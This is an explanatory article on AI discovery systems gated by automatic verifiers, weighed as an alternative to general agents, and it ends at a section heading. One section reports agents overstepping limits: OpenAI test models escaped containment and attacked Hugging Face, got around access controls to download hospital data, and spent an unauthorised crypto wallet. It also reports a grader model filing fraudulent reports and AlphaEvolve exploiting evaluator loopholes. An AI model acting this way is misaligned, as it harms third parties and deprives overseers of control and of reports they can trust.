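# Narrow AI discovery systems with automatic verifiers as an alternative to general agents

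## The proposal and the five premises it rests on

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems search for proofs, algorithms, molecules or engineering designs and return only answers that pass an automatic check. One proposal is to invest much more in these systems and much less in autonomous agents that can do almost anything a person can do at a computer. Its supporters hope that society would still get a large share of AI's scientific and economic value, without the dangers of such agents.

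A mathematician with an unproved conjecture can write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and pass it to a program that searches for proofs. Some hours later the program returns a candidate proof, which Lean accepts or rejects. If Lean accepts it, the mathematician does not need to know how the program found it or how many failed attempts came first. Alternatively, the mathematician could give an agent a computer, an online account and the goal of settling the conjecture. The agent might read the literature, write to other mathematicians, rent computing time and run its own code. It may well get further than the search program, but it affects the world from its first action, long before there is a result to check.

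The proof-searching program has a generator that proposes candidate answers. It works with a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects each candidate without assuming that its source is reliable. Verifier-gated discovery is search in which people release or use only the candidates that pass.

### Narrow and general, tool and agent

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls an AI system narrow when its developers trained it for one task or a small family of tasks, so a new task requires new training. A general system handles many tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. Frontier language models are the standard example. Aguirre adds that the range of a general system's behaviour is hard to foresee. A top chess program makes moves that no human could have foreseen, but it only plays chess. By contrast, GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text,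 and it gained abilities they had neither predicted nor intended.

A tool gives a person a result or a bounded service and leaves the important decisions to that person. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A general agent is built on a general model and can act in many domains. There is no sharp line between tools and agents. Aguirre describes a spectrum of autonomy that runs from passive systems, which supply information, to systems that act with hardly any oversight.

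Autonomy and competence are different properties, and a system can have one without much of the other. A thermostat runs all day without human input but is competent at almost nothing, while a superhuman chess program does nothing until somebody starts a game. The one real link between the two properties is reliability. Aguirre points out that if a task has 20 steps and each step succeeds 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). So a system needs a good deal of competence before anyone can sensibly leave it alone with a long job. Competence doesn't make the system autonomous, though, because somebody still has to give it tools, permissions and a goal.

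### From Google Maps to AI services

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made an early and influential case for building AI that is competent but not autonomous. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute. Its staff expected a vastly superhuman AI to pursue some overarching goal and wanted to work out how to give it a good one. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome from such an AI above 90%, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument that its goal was safe.

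The proposed alternative was software like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky generalised this into two short programs, an agent and a tool. Both first use an existing data set D to work out which action A would maximise some quantity P. The agent then carries out A, while the tool only displays A, its likely effects and the other high-scoring options. On this picture, all the intelligence is in the shared first step, so a developer can make the system as intelligent as they like without writing the instruction to carry out A.

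Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a tool would have to gather data, which is already a way of acting, and answered that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend what people should collect next. Another objection was that people will build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. Karnofsky thought this justified security measures against reckless developers but didn't show that agents were safe.

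The argument depends on being able to separate calculation from execution, which Karnofsky believed was possible in most or all modern software. This looks less secure for present-day language models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from lines of code that a programmer can swap. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he redescribed the tool as a "planning Oracle". According to the short entry on tool AI at the forum LessWrong, he listed several ways in which such a system is about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. If a plan is too complicated for its reader to understand, the reader's approval is not much of a check. Verifier-gated discovery can be seen as a response to this, since it replaces the reader's judgement with a procedure that isn't subject to fatigue or persuasion. However, it only covers questions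 for which somebody can write such a procedure.

K. Eric Drexler (2019) broadened the idea considerably in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that even very fast progress doesn't require what many writers on advanced AI had pictured, a single agent that improves itself until it is far beyond human control. If advances in AI let people automate every human task incrementally, then people can automate AI research the same way, because it consists of human tasks. The result is a growing collection of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. Some of these may be agents, but Drexler has in mind stable agents that developers build for particular tasks.

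Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, yet still only translate text. The word "narrow" is therefore ambiguous, because a system can have a narrow task and very broad knowledge. Karnofsky's tool was not narrow either, and his 2012 post calls it a "tool-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Drexler and Karnofsky both wanted to limit what AI systems do in the world, and were not much concerned about how much the systems know.

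### Where Aguirre puts the danger

Aguirre contributes a diagram of three overlapping circles for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the most acute risks come from systems with high levels of all three properties, a combination that in early 2025 Aguirre considered unique to humans. Systems with two of the properties are useful and need careful management, while those with only one are easier to manage.

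| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | Low | Low | Superhuman at Go | Intelligence only |
| Driverless car | High | Low | High at driving | Autonomy and intelligence |
| Frontier chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Generality and intelligence |
| Research agent with web access, software tools and a long assignment | High | High | High | In or near the centre |

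AlphaGo, the car and the passive general system are Aguirre's own examples. For the research agent, Aguirre named OpenAI's Deep Research, then just released, as a strong move towards the centre. A weaker chatbot would be placed differently, since Aguirre puts a small language model in the generality circle alone. AlphaGo scores low for autonomy, although it picks its own moves and Aguirre elsewhere in the essay counts Go programs among "narrow superhuman agents". Its autonomy is limited because its only possible actions are moves in a board game. The proof-searching program belongs beside AlphaGo if its generator is a narrow system, and with the chatbot if its generator is a general model that can only pass candidates to Lean.

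A system outside the centre of the diagram can still cause harm. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on alternatives in Keep The Future Human, compares tool AI to a chainsaw and contrasts it with a pet tiger. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should face stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. The diagram mainly covers the risk that people lose control of a system, and it is less useful for judging what people might do with one.

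### Why advocates fear general agents

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio offers hypotheses about how this misbehaviour arises. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, most of it by people pursuing goals. They then use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, partly on tasks that involve software tools. The finished system behaves as if it were still pursuing whatever its training rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control over its circumstances would help with almost any goal, so one should expect some of this behaviour even though no developer asked for it. More capable systems are also better at finding ways to do these things, which implies that misbehaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow.

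In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped their containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, and not everyone accepts the word "rogue". The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had done what its operators asked and had cheated to do it. His account is hardly more reassuring, because advocates of narrow systems fear agents that do exactly this while carrying out an ordinary assignment.

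OpenAI later published a list of such cases, which had reached 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case from June, an internal model working on a research task was blocked by a government website, got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical had come up several times in its written reasoning. In another case, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to finish the task. In its reasoning, it described the funds as "effectively abandoned". It made the payment on June 26, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

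In these cases, agents took unauthorised actions during fairly ordinary assignments, sometimes months before anybody noticed. The cases do not show that catastrophe is near, because the harm was small and a rate can't be calculated from 19 incidents without the number of runs. OpenAI responded in part by cutting its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, a small step in the direction that tool-AI advocates recommend.

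### The five premises

The case for verifier-gated discovery as an alternative to general agents can be put as five premises.

1. A passed check can be trusted even if the searcher cannot. When the verifier accepts an answer, the answer meets the stated requirement, whatever produced it.
2. Releasing only checked results removes the main dangers. This requires that the generator has no other way of affecting the world, and that the accepted results are not themselves a serious danger.
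3. Strong discovery does not need general agents. A more demanding version holds that it does not need general models either.
4. Such discovery yields much of the value that people want from AI.
5. Investment can be steered to this route and kept there, even when a competitor might gain by leaving it.

Premises 1 and 2 support the claim that the route is safe, and premises 3 and 4 support the claim that it is worth taking. If premise 5 fails, verifier-gated discovery may still be worth funding, but general agents will arrive alongside it, so it will not have been an alternative to them. The verifiers in premise 1 are checks that do not depend on a second model behaving well. OpenAI often uses one AI model to grade another, but according to Forlini, one of these graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings on October 6, 2026.

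Tool-AI advocates are most united on premises 3 and 4. Drexler holds that services can deliver the value of general-purpose AI. Aguirre writes that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little", but concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive, which Keep The Future Human describes as a real drawback. This support may not fully extend to discovery systems with automatic verifiers, because the tools these advocates have in mind include chatbots, translators and planning aids, and no automatic procedure can certify much of what those produce. Someone could agree that tools are valuable and still doubt that much of the value comes from output that can be checked automatically.

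Aguirre and Drexler both support premise 2 with qualifications. Aguirre judges tool AI to be "probably, in principle" manageable, and Drexler devotes a section to the risks of AI services, including their use by bad actors. They disagree outright on premise 5. Drexler sees remarkably little incentive to build risky self-transforming agents in a world that already has good services, while Aguirre sees companies and governments racing towards AGI and expects that only binding limits will stop them. Aguirre and Karnofsky differ on premise 1. Aguirre thinks mathematical proof may be one of the few safeguards strong enough to rely on, but Karnofsky quoted with approval a warning from Wei Dai, a commenter on LessWrong, that people might prove an AI design safe and then find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of safety.

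Advocates of guaranteed safe AI, who seek quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, rely most on premise 1. They want to prove things about the system as well as its answers, for example that a human can always shut it down. If that worked, they would need premise 3 less, because their guarantees could cover an agent. Bengio's position is between the two camps. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would aim to understand rather than pursue goals, and that could also serve as a guardrail for agents. This proposal fits what premise 3 says about agents, but it doesn't support the idea that narrow models are enough.

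The critics mostly don't dispute premise 1, at least for mathematics. Yudkowsky objects to premise 2, and his objection is strongest when the output is a plan for acting in the world and weakest when it is a proof in Lean. The essayist Gwern Branwen disputes premises 3 and 5, arguing that agents will outperform tools and that competition will therefore push developers towards building them.

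## How a discovery system with a verifier works

Nearly all search programs with verifiers run the same loop, whatever they look for. Someone first states the problem in a form that lets a computer test candidate solutions. The generator proposes a batch of candidates, and the verifier tests each one. The program stores the most promising candidates, gives some of them back to the generator as starting points, and begins another round. It stops when a candidate is good enough or the budget runs out.

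Some checks, such as whether a proof is valid, can only return yes or no. An evaluator is a verifier that also returns a score, such as the number of spheres that fit in a box. The program can use the score to tell which attempts came close and build on them in the next round.

### Why cheap checking pays

Many problems are far easier to check than to solve. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that its system found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Anyone with the coordinates can quickly confirm this by having a computer measure each sphere's distance from the centre and the distances between all 175,528 pairs of spheres. There is no comparably quick method for finding such an arrangement.

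Suppose that each candidate is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N candidates is right is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. It takes 1/p candidates on average to get a correct one, and the program has to generate and check every one of them, so:

expected cost of a success = (cost to generate + cost to check) / p

If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries, and each candidate costs 2 cents to generate and 0.1 cents to check, the expected cost of a solution is $0.021 / 0.001 = $21. A thousand tries succeed with probability 63%, and three thousand tries, which cost $63, succeed with probability 95%. If an expert had to read every candidate at $50 each, the same model, at the same success rate, would have an expected cost of about $50,000 per solution.

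The formula is somewhat optimistic. Attempts by the same model tend to resemble each other, so the chance of success usually grows more slowly with N than it would if they were independent. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the check accepts a wrong answer. Even with cheap checks, a search is expensive when p is tiny. If p is one in a billion, the expected cost at the same prices is $21 million.

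Storing good candidates is the main remedy for a tiny p. If a solution needs two separate ideas, each of which turns up once in a thousand tries, waiting for both to appear in one candidate would cost about $21,000. But if an evaluator gives a higher score to a candidate with one of the ideas, the program can keep that candidate and look for the other idea from there, which would cost about $42 in total. Real problems rarely divide up so neatly, but keeping partial solutions is why a search guided by a good score can reach answers that repeated guessing would almost never find.

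### AlphaEvolve, step by step

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Its user supplies an evaluation function, usually in Python, which takes a proposed solution and returns one or more numbers to maximise. The user also supplies a starting program, which must run but can be very crude, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The user can also provide background material such as equations, papers or advice.

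Each round has four steps.

1. A sampler draws a parent program and some other past programs from a database. It puts them into a prompt together with their scores and instructions for proposing a change.
2. A model from Gemini, Google's family of general language models, replies with edits. Each edit quotes a stretch of the existing code and gives a replacement for it.
3. The system applies the edits to the parent program and runs the evaluation function on the result.
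4. The new program goes into the database with its score.

The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was quick and supplied most of the proposals, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. To save money, the user can order tests by difficulty, so that only programs that do well on the easy ones go on to the hard ones. Novikov and colleagues considered it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing time evaluating a single candidate.

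The database keeps a variety of programs rather than only the highest scorers, because a population of near-identical programs soon stops producing new ideas. It maintains this variety partly by borrowing from methods in which separate populations evolve side by side. Gemini does not change during the search. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, AlphaEvolve does no training on the target problem, so whatever the system has learned about that problem is in the stored programs and the prompts.

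AlphaEvolve optionally lets users have a language model grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. This is fairly harmless if the grade only guides the search, but if a claim about the final answer depends on the grade, the user has to trust a model's judgement rather than an automatic verifier.

Novikov and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they used only a small model, when they left the background out of the prompt, and when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its best past attempts. So the language model and the evolutionary loop both contribute to the results.

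AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in January 2024. It used the same kind of loop to improve a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and found new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics. FunSearch relied on small models and needed millions of samples, so each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve edits programs of several hundred lines and typically needs only thousands of samples. Better generators raised p in the cost formula, which made it practical to run checks that need much more computation.

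There is some evidence that the design also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, the grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics and machine learning. When two 2×2 matrices A and B are multiplied by the textbook method, each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products, which makes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, set out all seven products, two of which are:

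m₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

m₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

In the sum m₁ + m₂ the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top right entry of the answer. The textbook method also uses two multiplications for this entry, but reusing m₁ and m₂ in other entries reduces the total number of multiplications.

A multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices has the same form. It is a list of r products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of A's entries by a weighted sum of B's entries. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives the general formula:

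AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + L₂(A)R₂(B)P₂ + … + Lᵣ(A)Rᵣ(B)Pᵣ

Here L and R are the weighted sums, and each P is a 4×4 matrix of weights that determines how much of the product goes into each entry of the answer. The smallest possible r is the rank of the problem.

To check a scheme, a computer multiplies out the brackets and compares the coefficients with their required values. A, B and the answer have 16 entries each, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, each with a required value of 0 or 1. If they all match, the scheme is correct for every pair of 4×4 matrices. The arithmetic must be exact, so Epoch AI's version of the test accepts fractions but rejects decimals. For a scheme with 48 products, the computer adds up fewer than 200,000 terms. Finding such a scheme is much harder, because it contains 2,304 weights. Even if every weight had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^1,000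 combinations.

Mathematicians count only the multiplications because these schemes also work on blocks. A large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices, and multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them. Applying Strassen's method twice to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48. A matrix with 1,024 rows can be divided into 4×4 grids five times in succession, so the count falls from 49⁵ (about 282 million) to 48⁵ (about 255 million), or about 10% fewer. For matrices with n rows, the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.7925 instead of n^2.8074.

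AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for schemes, rather than proposing schemes directly. It started from a standard numerical optimiser. Each version of the program ran from many random starting points, and its score depended on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluation rounded the weights to whole or half numbers so that the schemes it scored were exact. The successful program was the result of 15 successive changes. Some of these, such as adding random noise and pulling the weights towards whole and half numbers, are things a human specialist might try.

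Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. The qualifier is needed because a scheme with 47 multiplications already existed for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and people knew of methods with fewer than 49 that don't work on blocks. Dumas and colleagues also mention in a footnote that somebody had announced a similar result earlier. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and improved on it for 14, leaving two where it fell short.

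The scheme was not very practical at first because its weights included complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1 and make every operation slower. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found an equivalent scheme that uses only fractions, but it needed 315 additions and scalings on top of the 48 multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) cut the 315 to 204 and presented variants that need even fewer operations on large matrices. A rough comparison of leading terms suggests that the best variant from 2025 would overtake the comparable form of Strassen's method only for matrices with billions of rows, while the best from 2026 would do so at about 4,500 rows. This comparison ignores the time real computers spend moving data.

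Nobody has found a scheme with 47 multiplications for ordinary numbers, and Epoch AI lists the problem as open. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) confirms all 4,096 coefficients of one 48-term scheme and proves that any shorter scheme must differ from it in at least 13 terms, so small adjustments to that scheme won't produce a shorter one.

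For very large matrices, researchers study the exponent ω, the lowest power of n at which the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices can grow. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They optimised about 7 million parameters, and a theorem guarantees that any values that satisfy the constraints prove a bound, however they were found. Their own new optimiser produced about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve produced the rest by refining that optimiser.

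### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

A single success could be a lucky choice of problem. Novikov and colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, matching the best known construction on about 75% of them and beating it on about 20%. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The group, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, set out to report failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and sometimes fell well short of it.

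The group mostly used "search mode", in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for a good object within a fixed time, say 100 seconds. A call to Gemini is slow and takes a lot of compute, but the program it produces can run millions of trials that each take little. In the harder "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve sees good solutions only for small sizes and has to write a program that solves the problem for every size.

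Their cost measurements fit the formula well. For one problem about functions overlapping with shifted copies of themselves, the group compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per word read and 30 times less per word written. The cheap model needed roughly twice as many calls, so it was still much cheaper overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars in model fees. On a harder problem, however, it never found the most elaborate constructions, so its p for those was effectively zero and its low price per attempt didn't help.

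Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. This may understate the human effort, since the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system always did much better when a specialist used it. In one case, telling AlphaEvolve that a smaller construction existed was enough for it to start finding much smaller ones. They also found it exploiting loopholes in some of their evaluators. They judge it good at finding combinations of known ideas that nobody had the time to try, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

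Work on Kakeya sets shows that an evaluator's score is not always enough. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions that worked for every prime number the evaluator tried, but testing cannot cover infinitely many primes. The mathematicians gave the construction to Deep Think, a reasoning system based on Gemini, which produced a proof and a formula for the set's size. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, then translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof used more advanced mathematics and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

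### Savings at Google and uses elsewhere

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign incoming jobs to machines. A bad assignment can leave a machine with spare processors but no free memory. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking the machines, which Novikov and colleagues tested in a simulator on past workloads and then on recent ones that the search had not used. After Google deployed the formula, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The formula can't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that have already passed other software's suitability checks.

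In another project, AlphaEvolve improved the way Google's chips divide up large matrix multiplications. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of a widely used component of language models by 32%. During that search, the system compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve simplified a chip circuit too, but Google's other design tools found the same improvement independently.

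By May 2026 the list of uses had grown considerably. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) includes:

- 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, for a model that corrects DNA sequencing data
- a rise from 14% to over 88% in how often a model finds workable solutions to a power-grid problem
- quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs
- delivery routes 10.4% more efficient for the logistics company FM Logistic
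- training and running some of the chemistry models of the software company Schrödinger about four times faster

All the figures for deployments and commercial uses, including the 0.7% and the 1%, come from Google alone. Employees of Schrödinger and of PacBio, which makes DNA sequencers, praise the results in Google's announcement, but their quotes contain no measurements. The power-grid benefits come from simulations, according to Kohli and Vahdat in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*. The figures may well be right, but nobody outside Google can check the ones for its data centres the way a sceptic can check the 48-multiplication scheme on a laptop.

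### AlphaProof and formal proof

AlphaProof applies the loop to proofs in Lean. Its generator is a neural network that receives the state of an unfinished proof, meaning the facts available and the statements still to be proved. The network suggests next steps and estimates how promising the state is. A tree search, similar to the ones in chess and Go programs, tries the suggestions and concentrates on the promising branches. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow and computes what remains to be proved after each valid one.

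Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts or rejects each finished proof. It gives no partial score, so the network's own estimates guide the search instead. Bad estimates can waste search time, but they don't affect which proofs Lean accepts.

The network first learned from ordinary text and code, and then from proofs that people had written in Lean. Google DeepMind next used a version of Gemini to translate a large collection of informal problems into millions of formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Every proof that Lean accepted made the network more likely to suggest similar steps. This method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards: developers train a model by rewarding answers that an automatic check accepts. This stage needs no human-written solutions, and even a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the system can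 train on. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variations of the question and trains on those before trying the original again. AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A short Python function | A program of up to several hundred lines | A proof in Lean |
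| Generator | A small language model | General Gemini models | A network trained for Lean, with tree search |
| Check | A scoring function | One or more scoring functions | Lean's kernel |
| What carries over to later attempts | Stored programs | Stored programs | Changes to the network itself |

Because of the difference in the last row, AlphaEvolve can move to a new field as soon as somebody writes an evaluation function, while AlphaProof needed extensive training and can work only on questions that people can state in Lean. More recent systems mix the two approaches. AlphaProof Nexus puts language-model agents in a loop with Lean, according to *How DeepMind AlphaProof Nexus Cracks 56-Year-Old Math* (2026), a post on a site for software developers.

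### Predictors, robot laboratories and research agents

These systems work differently from other kinds of scientific AI that people often group with them, such as predictors. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one example. Another is the model behind Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), a catalogue of the likely effects of 9 billion single-letter changes to human DNA. Scientists can measure a predictor's accuracy on cases where they know the answer, but no quick procedure can remove the wrong entries from the catalogue, so users have to rely on the average accuracy or do an experiment. A predictor can serve as the generator or the evaluator in a discovery system, but if it is the evaluator, its mistakes become mistakes in the check.

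In a robot laboratory, software proposes an experiment, machines carry it out, and the result guides the next proposal. The loop is the same, but the check is a physical measurement, which makes it slower and much more expensive. If each experiment costs $100 and one candidate in a thousand works, a success costs about $100,000 in experiments, even if generating candidates costs almost nothing. Measurements are also noisy, so a candidate can pass by luck. And the laboratory has to make a substance before it can test it, so the check can't prevent the system from producing something dangerous. Novikov and colleagues left tasks that need manual experiments out of AlphaEvolve's scope.

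The boundary with research agents is harder to draw. Google calls AlphaEvolve a "coding agent", and it runs for thousands of steps without help. However, the user fixes the goal and the test in advance, and Gemini can only propose changes to the marked code. An open-ended research agent chooses its own tools and intermediate goals. Google (2026) describes teams of such agents that worked for hours or days and solved seven open problems. One was a conjecture by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and the agents verified the proof of it in Lean. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, likewise combined teams of agents with formal verification, which means proving by machine-checked logic that an object meets its specification. Lean's kernel checks such a team's finished proof exactly as it checks one from AlphaProof,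 but it doesn't check how the agents found it.

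## What a passed check proves, and how checks fail

Under premise 1, an accepted answer meets the stated requirement no matter what produced it. How close this is to true depends on the verifier. The six kinds of verifier below are ordered roughly by how much acceptance can establish, from most to least.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | The statement follows from the axioms, in every case it covers | The statement may not mean what people think, or the kernel may have a bug |
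| Exact computation | This particular object has the required property | The checking program may have a bug, or may compute the wrong property |
| Test suite | The candidate gave acceptable results on the inputs tried | It may fail on any other input |
| Simulator | The candidate works in a model of the world | The model may leave out something that matters |
| Learned scoring model | The candidate resembles ones with good scores in the training data | The score may be badly off, especially for unfamiliar candidates |
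| Physical experiment | This sample gave this measurement on this occasion | Noise, contamination or a misread instrument may explain the result |

Checks by a proof kernel and by exact computation are both close to certain, but a proof can cover many more cases. Multiplying out AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme checks only that scheme, while showing that a Kakeya construction works for every prime number took a proof. Test suites provide much less certainty than either. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, so a million tests leave almost all of them untried.

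Learned scoring models and noisy measurements have a further problem, because a search selects for high scores, including those raised by error. If a thousand candidates are equally mediocre and each one's score has a random error, the top score will usually be about three standard deviations too high, and the program will keep that candidate.

Physical experiments are hard to rank. They come last in the table because of their noise and cost, but they are also the only check that tests the thing itself rather than a description of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks them much higher, next to executable tests and well above a model's opinion. A-Lab, one of the survey's own examples, shows the difficulty. This robotic laboratory made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised doubts about how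 it had identified what it made.

### A proof in 17 million lines

The zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all its other zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

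On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model, after months of work. He published no paper, only Lean code, because written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The code had about 17 million lines in some 175,000 files. Only one of those files contained any comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The code was about seven times as long as Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics built by Lean users.

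One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Nobody had read it. The communities had instead worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for judging AI-generated Lean code:

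1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not something that only looks like it?
4. Is the proof valid, or did it get through because of a bug in the kernel?

The first question was unusually easy because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In that definition, the hypothesis is that any complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, while Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere.

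Compiling the code required a powerful machine, but dozens of people managed it. All of them got the same export file, which lists the proof's elementary steps.

The third question matters because a program could change the definition of the zeta function somewhere in 17 million lines, leaving a final theorem that reads exactly as it should but is trivial. To rule this out, community members wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement with its proof left blank. Two independent tools compared this statement, including the definitions it depends on, with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and both found that they were the same.

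For the fourth question, several separately written kernels checked the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the outcomes as they came in, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These four had finished within hours of the announcement:

| Checker | What it checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | All 175,187 modules, one by one | Accepted all |
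| nanoda, written in Rust | The full export | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, written in Lean | The full export, about 1.47 million declarations | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | All 175,187 modules, one by one | Accepted all, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |

An older copy of con-leche could neither accept nor reject the proof because it did not support one of the proof's constructions. Jay reports that other people's kernels in C# and Java also accepted the proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an extra axiom could assume the result. The export file is plain data, so malicious code in the original source could not interfere with a kernel that read only the export.

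### Why experts accepted a proof that nobody had read

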